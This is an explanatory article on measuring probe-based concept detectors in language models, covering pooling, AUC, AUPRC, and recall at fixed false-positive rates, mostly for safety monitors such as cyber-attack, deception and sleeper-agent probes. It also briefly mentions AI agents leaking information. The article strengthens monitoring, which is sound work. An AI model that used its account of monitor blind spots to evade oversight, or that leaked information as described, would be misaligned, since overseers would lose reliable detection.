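# Baselines and metrics for evaluating learned concept detectors in language models beyond AUC

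## What a concept detector is and what it means for one to be useful

A concept detector is a function that takes the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a text and returns a score for how strongly a concept is present in that text. The concept may be a topic, a sentiment, a lie, or a request for help with a cyber-attack. Researchers build detectors to study what models represent, and companies build them to monitor models in use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the work behind the detectors that Google runs on Gemini to catch requests for cyber-attacks. Detectors are attractive because they add little to the cost of running a model. The model already computes its internal numbers to answer the user, so a detector adds only a small calculation, while having a second language model of similar ability read every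 conversation could double the cost.

Authors often justify a new detector using only the area under the ROC curve (AUC) on a single dataset. To judge what conclusions that AUC can support, readers need to know how a detector turns a text into a score and what its user does with the score.

### From text to activations

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector: a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ runs to several thousand in mid-sized models. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and 48 in Google's Gemma-3-12B. In each layer an attention module brings in information from other tokens, and then a small feed-forward network (an MLP) transforms the vector at each token separately. Both add their output to what was already there:

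$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}))$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The activation of a token at layer $\ell$ is the vector $h_\ell$ at that token, so a text of 200 tokens has 200 activations at every layer.

Building a detector requires choosing a layer, usually one near the middle. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) uses layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. The choice of token also matters. In these models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation is computed from the whole text.

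### Four ways to build a detector

Most detectors use a dot product between an activation and a fixed direction $w$. This is based on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and that the length of an activation along that direction roughly measures how strongly the concept is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, lists the hypothesis among the field's unproven working assumptions. A detector can work even if the hypothesis isn't true of every concept, because it only needs a direction that separates examples with the concept from examples without it.

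Difference-in-means is the simplest way to find one. It takes the average activation of texts with the concept (the positives) and subtracts the average activation of texts without it (the negatives):

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h, \qquad s(h) = w \cdot h$$

Here $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the two sets of activations and $s(h)$ is the score. If activations had only two coordinates, with the positives averaging $(2, 2)$ and the negatives $(1, 1)$, the direction would be $(1, 1)$ and a new activation $(3, 1)$ would score 4.

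A logistic probe finds its direction by training. (A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on a model's activations with labelled examples, while the model's own weights stay frozen.) It turns the dot product into a probability $p$ and adjusts $w$ and an offset $b$ to make the cross-entropy loss over the labels $y$ as small as possible:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \quad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \min_{w,b} \; -\sum_i \big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

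The two methods can disagree because difference-in-means ignores how widely the examples within each class vary. Suppose that in the two-coordinate case the first coordinate has a variance of 100 within each class, perhaps because it also tracks the length of the text, and the second has a variance of 1. Difference-in-means still weights them equally, so noise in the first obscures the signal in the second. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compares difference-in-means with a direction that corrects for this, $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of the means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the classes. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, this direction is $(0.01, 1)$, which gives the noisy coordinate very little weight. A logistic probe approaches the same direction when both classes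 are Gaussian with equal covariance and there are many examples, but this is not guaranteed when there are fewer examples than dimensions, as is usually the case.

An attention-pooled probe looks at all the tokens of a text and learns which of them to weigh. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, give it two trained vectors, a query $q$ that sets the weight of each token and a value $v$ that scores it:

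$$s = \sum_t a_t \,(v \cdot h_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_u e^{q \cdot h_u}}$$

The weights $a_t$ are positive and sum to one. Kramár and colleagues first pass each activation through a small neural network, then use several such query–value pairs.

The remaining method starts without labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few active units out of a very large number, from about 16,000 to a million in the ones Kantamneni and colleagues used. Each unit is a latent, and the value of latent $j$ can serve as a detector by itself:

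$$z_j = \phi(w_j \cdot h + b_j)$$

The function $\phi$ sets low values to zero, so a latent is zero on most tokens. Training does not specify which concepts the latents should represent, so a user has to find a latent that matches the concept of interest. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts and changing model outputs, tests two ways to do this. One takes the latent whose automatically written description names the concept. The other runs labelled texts through the SAE and keeps the latent that best separates positives from negatives. The second method uses labels too, but only to choose among existing directions.

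### From token scores to one score per text

Labels usually apply to whole texts, but every formula above except the attention-pooled one scores a single activation. The token scores therefore have to be combined into one score per text, a step called pooling. As an example, texts A and B have five tokens each. The tokens in text A score 0.1, 0.2, 4.0, 0.3 and 0.4, as they might if one phrase expresses the concept. Every token in text B scores 1.5. For the attention row, we assume the query puts a weight of 0.6 on the third token of text A and 0.1 on each of the others.

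| Pooling rule | Text A | Text B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.4 | 1.5 | B |
| Mean | 1.0 | 1.5 | B |
| Maximum | 4.0 | 1.5 | A |
| Attention | 2.5 | 1.5 | A |

The ranking of the texts changed even though the token scores stayed the same. The maximum favours texts with at least one high-scoring token, and longer texts are more likely to contain one. The mean suits a concept that is spread over the whole text, such as the sentiment of a review, but one dangerous sentence in a document of many thousand tokens hardly changes it. Other rules fall between the two. For example, McKenzie and colleagues average the scores within a sliding window and then take the highest average.

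The name of a pooling rule does not always specify the calculation. A linear detector gives the same result whether one averages the activations and then scores the average or scores each token and then averages the scores, but the order matters when taking a maximum. Suppose two tokens have activations $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$ and the detector's direction is $(1, 1)$. Both tokens score 3, so the maximum score is 3. Taking the maximum of each coordinate first gives $(3, 3)$, which scores 6 and corresponds to no token in the text. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) defines its maximum over the activations, whereas Wu and colleagues define theirs over the scores. Kantamneni and colleagues object to the coordinate-wise version because they think single coordinates of an activation are unlikely to mean anything. Wu and colleagues also describe their pooling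 as a maximum where they define the task and as a mean where they present the detection results, so anyone repeating the experiment has to work out which applies.

Pooling is therefore as much a part of the detector as the direction is. Sadeghi and Becker also point out that activations in the middle of a text have a different mean and spread from those at the last token, so a direction fitted on last tokens may not work on other tokens. If two papers compare "difference-in-means" with "a linear probe" but pool differently, the difference in their results may come from the pooling alone.

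### Thresholds, errors and the ROC curve

To turn scores into decisions, someone sets a threshold, and the detector flags every text that scores above it. Suppose a detector for cyber-attack requests runs on 1,000 requests, 100 of which ask for help with an attack. With the threshold at 0.7, it sorts them as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack requests | 80 | 20 | 100 |
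| Harmless requests | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

This is a confusion table, and four quantities come straight out of it:

- Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of positives that the detector flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that it flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that are positive: 80 of 125, or 64%.
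- The base rate is the share of positives in the data: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.

Recall and the false-positive rate each use one row of the table, so they stay the same when the ratio of attacks to harmless requests changes. Precision uses both rows, so it does change. With 9,000 more harmless requests of the same kind, the detector raises 450 more false alarms but catches the same 80 attacks, so precision drops to 14%.

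The threshold itself is a policy choice. Kramár and colleagues set theirs on a separate validation set, by minimising a weighted sum of the error rates in which false alarms on ordinary requests weigh most. Moving it trades one kind of error for the other:

| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Harmless flagged | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 9 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 80 | 45 | 80% | 5% |
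| 0.4 | 95 | 180 | 95% | 20% |

As the threshold falls, recall and the false-positive rate both rise from 0%, when it is above every score and nothing is flagged, to 100%, when it is below every score and everything is flagged. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the two rates at every threshold, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. The curve for a detector that scores at random stays near the diagonal, while the curve for a perfect detector goes up the left edge and then along the top. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative. Only the order of the scores affects the curve, so a probe has the same curve whether it reports the raw dot product or the probability.

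### Four claims about a detector

The claim that a detector "works" may mean that a probe can read the concept from the activations, that the detector is good enough to use, that it is better than the alternatives, or that the model uses the representation the detector found. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others.

Saying that a probe can read a concept from the activations means that they contain information about the concept. To test this, we need to compare the probe's score with what the same probe could achieve without that information. Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, says that whether a score of 87.8 is high or low depends on the control. Researchers can compare it with the score from always guessing the most common class, from a probe on a version of the model with randomised weights, or from a probe trained on random labels,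 which it can fit only by memorising.

Passing these controls does not establish what the score measures. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows this with two scores for restaurant reviews. Let $T$ be 1 if a review praises the service and 0 if it does not, and let $N$ do the same for the food. The scores are $s_1 = T$ and $s_2 = T + 0.5N$. Reviews that praise the service score at least 1 under $s_2$ and all others score at most 0.5, so both scores separate the classes perfectly and have the same ROC curve. But changing only whether a review praises the food changes $s_2$ and not $s_1$. To tell the scores apart, an experimenter needs pairs of reviews that differ in whether they praise the food but agree on the service. Collecting more reviews without such pairs would not help.

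Whether a detector is good enough to use depends on how many false alarms and missed attacks are tolerable in its application. The experiment can't determine these limits, so someone has to set them and then test the detector against them on data like the data it will process. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the tolerable rate of false alarms depends on what happens after a flag, because a false alarm that interrupts a user does far more harm than one that sends the conversation to a second, more careful check. The choice of negative examples matters just as much. Kramár and colleagues note that attack requests closely resemble questions from people who defend computer systems, and a test without such hard negatives would be too easy.

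That test can be run on the detector alone, but showing that the detector is better than the alternatives requires comparing it with them. A developer who wants to catch attack requests could also prompt a language model to say whether a text is one (a prompted classifier), fine-tune a smaller model for the task, or train a classifier on word counts. A fair comparison runs all the methods on the same texts, tunes each with similar care, and reports what each costs to run. A detector may be good enough to use but still pointless because a simpler method does equally well, or it may beat every alternative and still be too unreliable to deploy.

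Saying that the model itself uses the representation is a different, causal claim. Belinkov objects that the model and the probe are trained separately, so the probe's success shows that activations correlate with the concept, but not whether the concept affects what the model writes. Testing this requires changing the activation, for instance by adding the concept's direction to it (steering), and checking whether the output changes as predicted. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) argues that studying the probe's weights cannot replace this test, since the features that align best with the probe need not be the ones that drive behaviour.

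For monitoring, though, the causal question often doesn't need to be answered. Barez and colleagues observe that a safety filter has to detect a danger but need not explain the mechanism behind it, so a correlation is enough if it holds up in use. A researcher who claims that a direction *is* the model's representation of deception needs more evidence than a high AUC.

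## What AUC measures and what it leaves out

AUC measures how well a detector puts texts in order. To compute it, pair every positive text with every negative text and find the share of pairs in which the positive scores higher. A tie counts as half:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s_i^+ > s_j^-] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i^+ = s_j^-]\Big)$$

Here $s_i^+$ and $s_j^-$ are the scores of positive $i$ and negative $j$, $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positives and negatives, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose three positives score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three negatives score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1.

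| | Negative, 0.8 | Negative, 0.5 | Negative, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive, 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive, 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The positive scores higher in six of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. If the middle negative scored 0.6 instead of 0.5, it would tie with a positive, and the AUC would be 5.5/9, or 0.61.

The area under the ROC curve is the same number. As the threshold falls from above 0.9, the curve rises by a third each time the threshold passes a positive and moves right by a third each time it passes a negative. The three steps to the right are at heights of 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so the area is $\frac{1}{3}(\frac{1}{3}+\frac{2}{3}+1) = 0.67$. The area matches the pair count because the height at each of these steps is the share of positives that outscore that negative.

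### The drawbacks of AUC's merits

AUC needs no threshold. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) lists this as one of AUC's advantages, because researchers with the same data will get the same value without agreeing on any settings. But AUC averages recall equally over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%, and few users would accept most of those rates. Rates below 1% are a hundredth of that range, so they contribute at most 0.01 to the AUC. A detector that catches nothing at false-positive rates below 1% and everything at higher rates has an AUC of 0.99, but it is useless to a team that can tolerate only one false alarm per thousand requests.

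AUC also doesn't depend on the base rate, so researchers can estimate it on a balanced test set even if positives are rare in use. But precision falls as positives become rarer. If 100 of a million requests are attacks, a detector with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has the same AUC as on a balanced test set, but only about one in 600 of its flags is correct.

Any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves AUC unchanged, which helps when comparing a probe's dot product with the value of an SAE latent. But a threshold is a fixed point on the scale. Suppose the negatives' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a team sets the threshold at 2.33 to get a false-positive rate of 1%. If all scores are 2 points higher on a new kind of text, the AUC on those texts is unchanged, but the false-positive rate at the old threshold rises to 37%.

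### Two detectors with the same AUC

Let the negatives score N(0,1) under two detectors. Detector A's positives score N(2,1), and detector B's have a mean of 4.47 and a standard deviation of 3. The difference between a random positive and a random negative is also normal, with mean $\mu$ and variance $1+\sigma^2$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the positives. AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

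$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right), \qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{4.47}{\sqrt{10}}\right) \approx 0.921$$

$\Phi(x)$ is the probability that an N(0,1) variable is below $x$. To find the recall at a false-positive rate $f$, first find the threshold that a share $f$ of the negatives exceed, then the share of positives above it:

$$t = \Phi^{-1}(1-f), \qquad \text{recall} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - t}{\sigma}\right)$$

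At a false-positive rate of 1%, $t$ is 2.33. Recall is then 37% for A ($\Phi(-0.33)$) and 76% for B ($\Phi(0.71)$).

| FPR | Threshold | Recall of A | Recall of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 14% | 68% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 37% | 76% |
| 10% | 1.28 | 76% | 86% |
| 22% | 0.77 | 89% | 89% |
| 50% | 0.00 | 98% | 93% |

B's curve climbs steeply at the left edge and then flattens. A's curve starts lower, crosses B's at a false-positive rate of about 22%, and stays above it from there. A gains as much area to the right of the crossing as it loses to the left. The curves differ in shape because the scores of B's positives are widely spread. Many of them score higher than almost any negative, but 7% score below the average negative, compared with 2% of A's. B is much better for a monitor that must raise few false alarms. If a user has to catch 95% of positives, A is better because it would flag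 36% of negatives, while B would flag 68%.

Hand expects ROC curves to cross often in practice, because researchers tend to compare classifiers that perform similarly. He cites Provost and others, who compared several classifiers on ten datasets and found only one dataset where a single classifier was best at every threshold.

### Does AUC weigh errors consistently?

One could still defend AUC as a summary for users who don't yet know their threshold. Hand's main objection is that the averaging works differently for each detector. Let $\pi$ be the base rate, $R(t)$ the recall and $F(t)$ the false-positive rate at threshold $t$. Let a missed positive cost $2c$ and a false alarm $2(1-c)$, with $c$ between 0 and 1, so that both cost 1 when $c$ is 0.5. The expected cost per text is

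$$Q(t;c) = 2\big[c\,\pi\,(1-R(t)) + (1-c)(1-\pi)F(t)\big]$$

For each value of $c$, some threshold minimises this cost. A user who is unsure about $c$ can give each possible value a weight and average the minimum costs. Hand shows that one set of weights makes the average equal to $4\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUC})$, so ranking detectors by AUC is the same as ranking them by this average. Those weights come from how often the detector produces each score. Because the best threshold for a given $c$ also depends on the detector's scores, two detectors get different weights for the same values of $c$.

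If half the texts are positive and a false alarm is ten times as bad as a missed positive, the best threshold is where positives are ten times as dense as negatives. That point is 2.15 for A and 2.68 for B. About 23% of A's scores and 36% of B's lie above it, so AUC gives cases where false alarms are at least this bad a weight of 23% when evaluating A and 36% when evaluating B. But how bad a false alarm is depends on the application and should be the same for both detectors. Hand compares using different weights to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres. His alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights on $c$ for every detector, by default a distribution that peaks at 0.5 and falls to zero at both extremes.

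Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the pair-counting definition involves no costs, so the objection does not affect it. They also dispute Hand's assumption that users always choose the best threshold. The best threshold on validation data may not be the best on new data. They draw $c$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and, independently, use the score of a randomly chosen text as the threshold. The expected cost is then

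$$2\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUC}) + \frac{\pi^2 + (1-\pi)^2}{2}$$

The expected cost at a random threshold falls as AUC rises, and the weights on the costs are the same for every detector. However, it would be strange for a user to choose a threshold at random. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, even a perfect detector has an expected cost of 0.25, because a random threshold often fails to separate the two.

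Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...?*, restate the objection without referring to costs. They convert each score to the probability that the text is positive and argue that beliefs about which probability to use as a threshold shouldn't depend on the detector. They make an exception for screening, where a team can check only a fixed share of cases. There the threshold has to differ between detectors, so AUC is coherent. But AUC treats every share as equally likely, even 90% of all cases, and they think this assumption is seldom if ever appropriate.

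Despite the dispute, AUC remains a valid measure of ranking. But it is not well suited to measuring how a monitor will perform for the users either side has in mind, because a monitoring team usually picks one threshold on validation data and keeps false alarms low.

### Partial AUC

If only low false-positive rates matter, researchers can restrict the average to them. The partial AUC up to a rate $f$, divided by $f$ so that it runs from 0 to 1, is the average recall over that range:

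$$\text{pAUC}(f) = \frac{1}{f}\int_0^f R\,dF$$

For $f$ = 1%, this is about 0.26 for detector A and 0.73 for detector B, a difference that the full AUC doesn't show. Without the division by $f$, the values are 0.0026 and 0.0073, so a reader has to know which version a paper uses.

The main drawback is that someone has to choose $f$, and different choices can favour different detectors. The estimate also relies on few examples. With 1,000 negatives, the ten highest-scoring ones determine the result up to a false-positive rate of 1%. A team that already knows the false-positive rate it can accept has little reason to average over lower rates instead of reporting recall at that rate.

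### The precision-recall curve

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, so it compares false alarms with correct flags rather than with all negatives. The area under it (AUPRC) is roughly the average precision at the thresholds where the detector flags another positive. In the six-score example, the positives rank first, third and fifth, and the precisions at those ranks are 1, 2/3 and 3/5, so the AUPRC is 0.76.

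Unlike AUC, AUPRC depends on the base rate. Detector A's AUPRC is about 0.92 when half the texts are positive, but about 0.27 when 1% are. Detector B's is about 0.75 at the 1% base rate, so AUPRC can distinguish the two detectors. However, AUPRC values from datasets with different base rates are not comparable.

Many researchers believe that AUPRC is the better measure when positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this is wrong as a general rule. They write both areas as averages over the scores of the positives:

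$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{t\sim s^+}\big[F(t)\big], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim s^+}\!\left[\frac{F(t)}{P(s>t)}\right]$$

$P(s>t)$ is the share of all texts that score above $t$. Dividing by it gives more weight to false alarms at high thresholds, where the detector flags few texts. Among the six scores, the negatives at ranks 2 and 4 each sit directly above a positive. Swapping either negative with the positive below it raises the AUC from 0.67 to 0.78. AUPRC rises from 0.76 to 0.87 if the swapped negative is at rank 2, but only to 0.81 if it is at rank 4.

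McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUC and AUPRC should depend on which errors matter. They recommend AUC for comparing methods without a particular use in mind, and for uses such as cancer screening, where missing a case is harmful and the threshold will be low. AUPRC suits uses where false alarms waste money, such as choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed AUPRC was better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only sources that don't make the claim.

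They also warn that AUPRC can favour groups with more positives, since those groups supply most of the high scores. In a simulation with two groups, one with 5% positives and one with 1%, they repeatedly made random changes to the ranking and kept the change that most improved a chosen metric. Both groups improved when that metric was AUC, but the AUC of the 1% group fell when it was AUPRC. The results on real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar base rates. A detector for several languages could have the same problem if attack requests are more common in one of them.

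If a monitor's false alarms are very harmful, this advice supports using AUPRC because of that harm. Rare positives make the problem worse, since there are more false alarms for each attack caught. The test set also needs a realistic base rate, or the measured precision will be too high.

### Removing and adding labels

A detector can also have a high AUC without matching the concept it is supposed to detect. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) study how to check whether a verbal description fits a unit of a neural network, such as a neuron, an SAE latent or the output of a probe. They propose two tests of the metrics used for this. Both start with a unit and labels for the concept that fits it best, then make the labels worse and check whether the metric falls.

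The missing-labels test removes each positive label with probability one half. This mimics a description that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats. The extra-labels test doubles the number of positive labels by relabeling random negatives as positive. This mimics a description that is too broad, such as "animals" for a unit that responds only to dogs. The researchers rescale every metric to run from 0 to 1 and count a drop only if it is larger than 0.001. To pass, a metric has to drop for more than 90% of units, both on real vision and language models and in simulations.

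AUC fails the missing-labels test, and a perfect detector shows why. Suppose that a concept is present in a share $\gamma$ of texts and that the detector scores 1 on those texts and 0 on all others. Removing half the labels moves some high-scoring texts into the negatives, where they make up a share $\gamma/(2-\gamma)$. Each ties with the remaining positives, so AUC falls from 1 by

$$\frac{\gamma}{2(2-\gamma)}$$

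The fall in AUC is 0.026 for a concept in 10% of texts and 0.00025 for one in 0.1%. The mislabelled texts are too small a share of the negatives to affect AUC much. Similarly, a detector for harmful requests in general could get a very high AUC as a detector for cyber-attack requests if other harmful requests are rare in the test set.

Two other metrics respond much more strongly. Both use a threshold and count the texts that are true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

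$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of texts that are both flagged and positive, divided by the number that are flagged, positive, or both. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it always ranks detectors in the same order as IoU. In the missing-labels test on a perfect detector, IoU falls by half and F1 by a third, no matter how rare the concept is.

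The next table shows the share of real units for which each metric fell. Correlation and cosine similarity both compare the list of scores with the list of labels. The only difference is that correlation first subtracts the mean from each list.

| Metric | Labels removed | Labels added |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, scores predict labels | 53% | 100% |
| AUC, labels predict scores | 95% | 59% |
| AUPRC, scores predict labels | 99% | 96% |
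| AUPRC, labels predict scores | 96% | 99% |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |

Papers on detectors compute AUC by using scores to predict labels. Oikarinen and colleagues call this "Inverse AUC" and use "AUC" for using labels to predict whether a unit is active. AUC fails their tests in both directions. The metrics that pass are correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1, and AUPRC when labels predict activity. They rate AUPRC in the usual direction borderline because it fails in simulation when half the texts contain the concept. Doubling the positive labels then makes almost every text a positive, so precision stays near 1.

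A good metric must pass the tests, but passing them doesn't guarantee that a metric is good. Cosine similarity passes, yet in a separate experiment it became almost useless at matching units to their concepts after the researchers added 1 to every activation. The other metrics were unaffected. The results also don't settle the argument over AUPRC, because McDermott and colleagues compare detectors on fixed labels, while these tests keep the detector fixed and change the labels. When Oikarinen and colleagues tested how well each metric identified the concepts of units whose concepts were already known, correlation did best, with an average score of 0.88. In the direction that detector papers use, AUC scored 0.76 and AUPRC 0.69.

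## Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of positives that a detector catches when its threshold is set to allow a chosen rate of false alarms. In papers it often appears as TPR@1%FPR, where TPR stands for true-positive rate. A monitoring team can choose the false-alarm rate it can tolerate and see what share of attacks the detector would catch at that rate.

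Statisticians call this approach Neyman–Pearson classification. Given a limit $\alpha$ on the false-positive rate, the goal is to find the threshold $t$ with the highest recall:

$$\max_t R(t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(t) \le \alpha$$

Recall can only fall as the threshold rises, so the best choice is the lowest threshold that meets the limit.

### Setting and freezing the threshold

To find this threshold, researchers score negatives that they did not use to train the detector and set the threshold so that a share $\alpha$ of them score above it. They then keep the threshold fixed and measure recall on the test data. With 1,000 held-out negatives and a limit of 1%, the threshold is the eleventh-highest score, because ten negatives score above it. The detector should flag only texts that score strictly above the threshold, because flagging ties as well would push the false-positive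 rate on the held-out negatives over the limit.

Reading recall off the test set's ROC curve is a shortcut that uses the test labels to choose the threshold, so the false-positive rate on the test set is 1% by construction. A team that deploys a monitor has no such labels for future traffic. If the threshold is fixed before testing, the false-positive rate on the test set can differ from the target, and a paper should report both rates. *NOS-Gate* (2026), a study of network-intrusion detectors, sets thresholds on early traffic for targets of 1% and 0.1%, then reports the rate that each threshold achieves on later traffic. In one experiment in Gao's *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 19% to 20% on the test set.

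### Why rare positives call for very low rates

Suppose a detector reads a million messages, 100 of which are positive. At a false-positive rate of 1%, detector B from the previous section has a recall of 76%. It catches 76 positives but also flags 1% of the 999,900 negatives, which is about 10,000 messages. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. In general, with base rate $\pi$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

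| FPR | Recall | Positives caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76% | 76 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 68% | 68 | 1,000 | 6.4% |
| 0.01% | 60% | 60 | 100 | 37% |

Lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% loses eight positives and removes 9,000 false alarms. Raising recall would improve precision far less. Even a detector that caught all 100 positives at a false-positive rate of 1% would have a precision of only 1%. For half the flags to be correct, false alarms must equal positives caught, so the false-positive rate has to be about $\pi R$. With one positive in 10,000 messages, that is below 0.01%.

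### How many negatives a test needs

Rates this low are hard to measure. Suppose that none of $n$ independent negatives scores above the threshold. If the true false-positive rate is $F$, the chance of this happening is $(1-F)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit on $F$ with 95% confidence:

$$(1-F)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad F = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996. With 50 negatives the limit is 5.8%, so a detector that raises no false alarms in such a test could still flag one harmless text in twenty. The measured rate also moves in steps of 2%, so a test with 50 negatives can't even produce a result of 1%. Solving for $n$ gives the smallest number of negatives that can support a claim:

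| Claimed FPR | Negatives needed, with no false alarms |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Some papers don't report recall at a low false-positive rate (FPR) when a dataset has too few negatives to estimate it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) requires at least 100 negatives for recall at 1% FPR and otherwise lists "n/a". One deception probe has an AUC of 0.948 on its own test set and 0.959 on another dataset, but neither has enough negatives for a recall figure. On a third dataset, which does, the probe's AUC is 0.669 and its recall at 1% FPR is 1.1%. Even a minimum of 100 is lenient, since a detector with no false positives among 100 negatives could still have a true FPR of 3%.

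A threshold that meets the limit on the held-out set may exceed it on new data, even when the held-out set has many negatives. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 examples each, with negatives drawn from N(0,1) and positives from N(2,1). In each dataset they chose the lowest threshold that at most 5% of the negatives exceeded. Only about half of these thresholds had a true false-positive rate below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the rate over five subsets of the negatives, did no better. Both results are expected, because the estimated rate is about as likely to be below the true rate as above it.

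Their solution is to leave a margin. Let $m$ be the number of held-out negatives above the threshold and $\delta$ the risk of exceeding the limit that the user will accept. The user picks the largest $m$ for which

$$\sum_{i=0}^{m} \binom{n}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{n-i} \le \delta$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $m$ or fewer false alarms if the true false-positive rate were exactly $\alpha$. With 1,000 negatives, a limit of 1% and a risk of 5%, $m$ is 4 instead of 10. The margin lowers detector A's recall from 37% to about 28%. If even $m = 0$ fails the condition, there are too few negatives to set any threshold with this guarantee. Gao reports this result for one experiment on web agents, which had 23 independent negatives when a limit of 10% requires 29. No threshold qualified, although the measured false-positive rate was zero.

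These formulas assume that the negatives are independent. *NOS-Gate* measures false alarms on about 3.7 million harmless examples per simulated network, but these are quarter-second windows cut from 64 streams of traffic. Neighbouring windows of one stream are likely to resemble each other, so the effective sample size may be much smaller. A text dataset made by rewording a few dozen templates can have the same problem.

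Estimating recall precisely also requires enough positives. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a probe detects 31 of 38 calls in which an AI agent leaks information. Its recall is 82%, but the 95% confidence interval is 67% to 91%.

### Which negatives, and what counts as one

A false-positive rate is always measured on a particular set of negatives. Suppose scores follow N(0,1) for ordinary messages, N(1,1) for hard negatives such as questions from security professionals, and N(2,1) for attack requests, as with detector A. A team could set the threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on either kind of negative.

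| Threshold set on | Threshold | FPR, ordinary | FPR, hard | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary messages | 2.33 | 1% | 9% | 37% |
| Hard negatives | 3.33 | 0.04% | 1% | 9% |

The same detector is "at 1% FPR" in both rows, but its recall is four times as high in one as in the other. Ordinary traffic is right for estimating how many alarms a team will have to handle. If hard negatives make up 1% of that traffic, they raise the overall false-positive rate only from 1% to 1.08%. But security professionals would trigger the alarm nine times as often as everyone else. A test on hard negatives also gives better evidence that the detector responds to attacks and not just to talk of computer security.

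Gao notes that a limit on the average false-positive rate does not limit the rate in each group, and that a team could instead require the rate in the worst group to stay below $\alpha$. Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) did something similar, calculating false-positive rates separately for coding and general questions and reporting the worse result.

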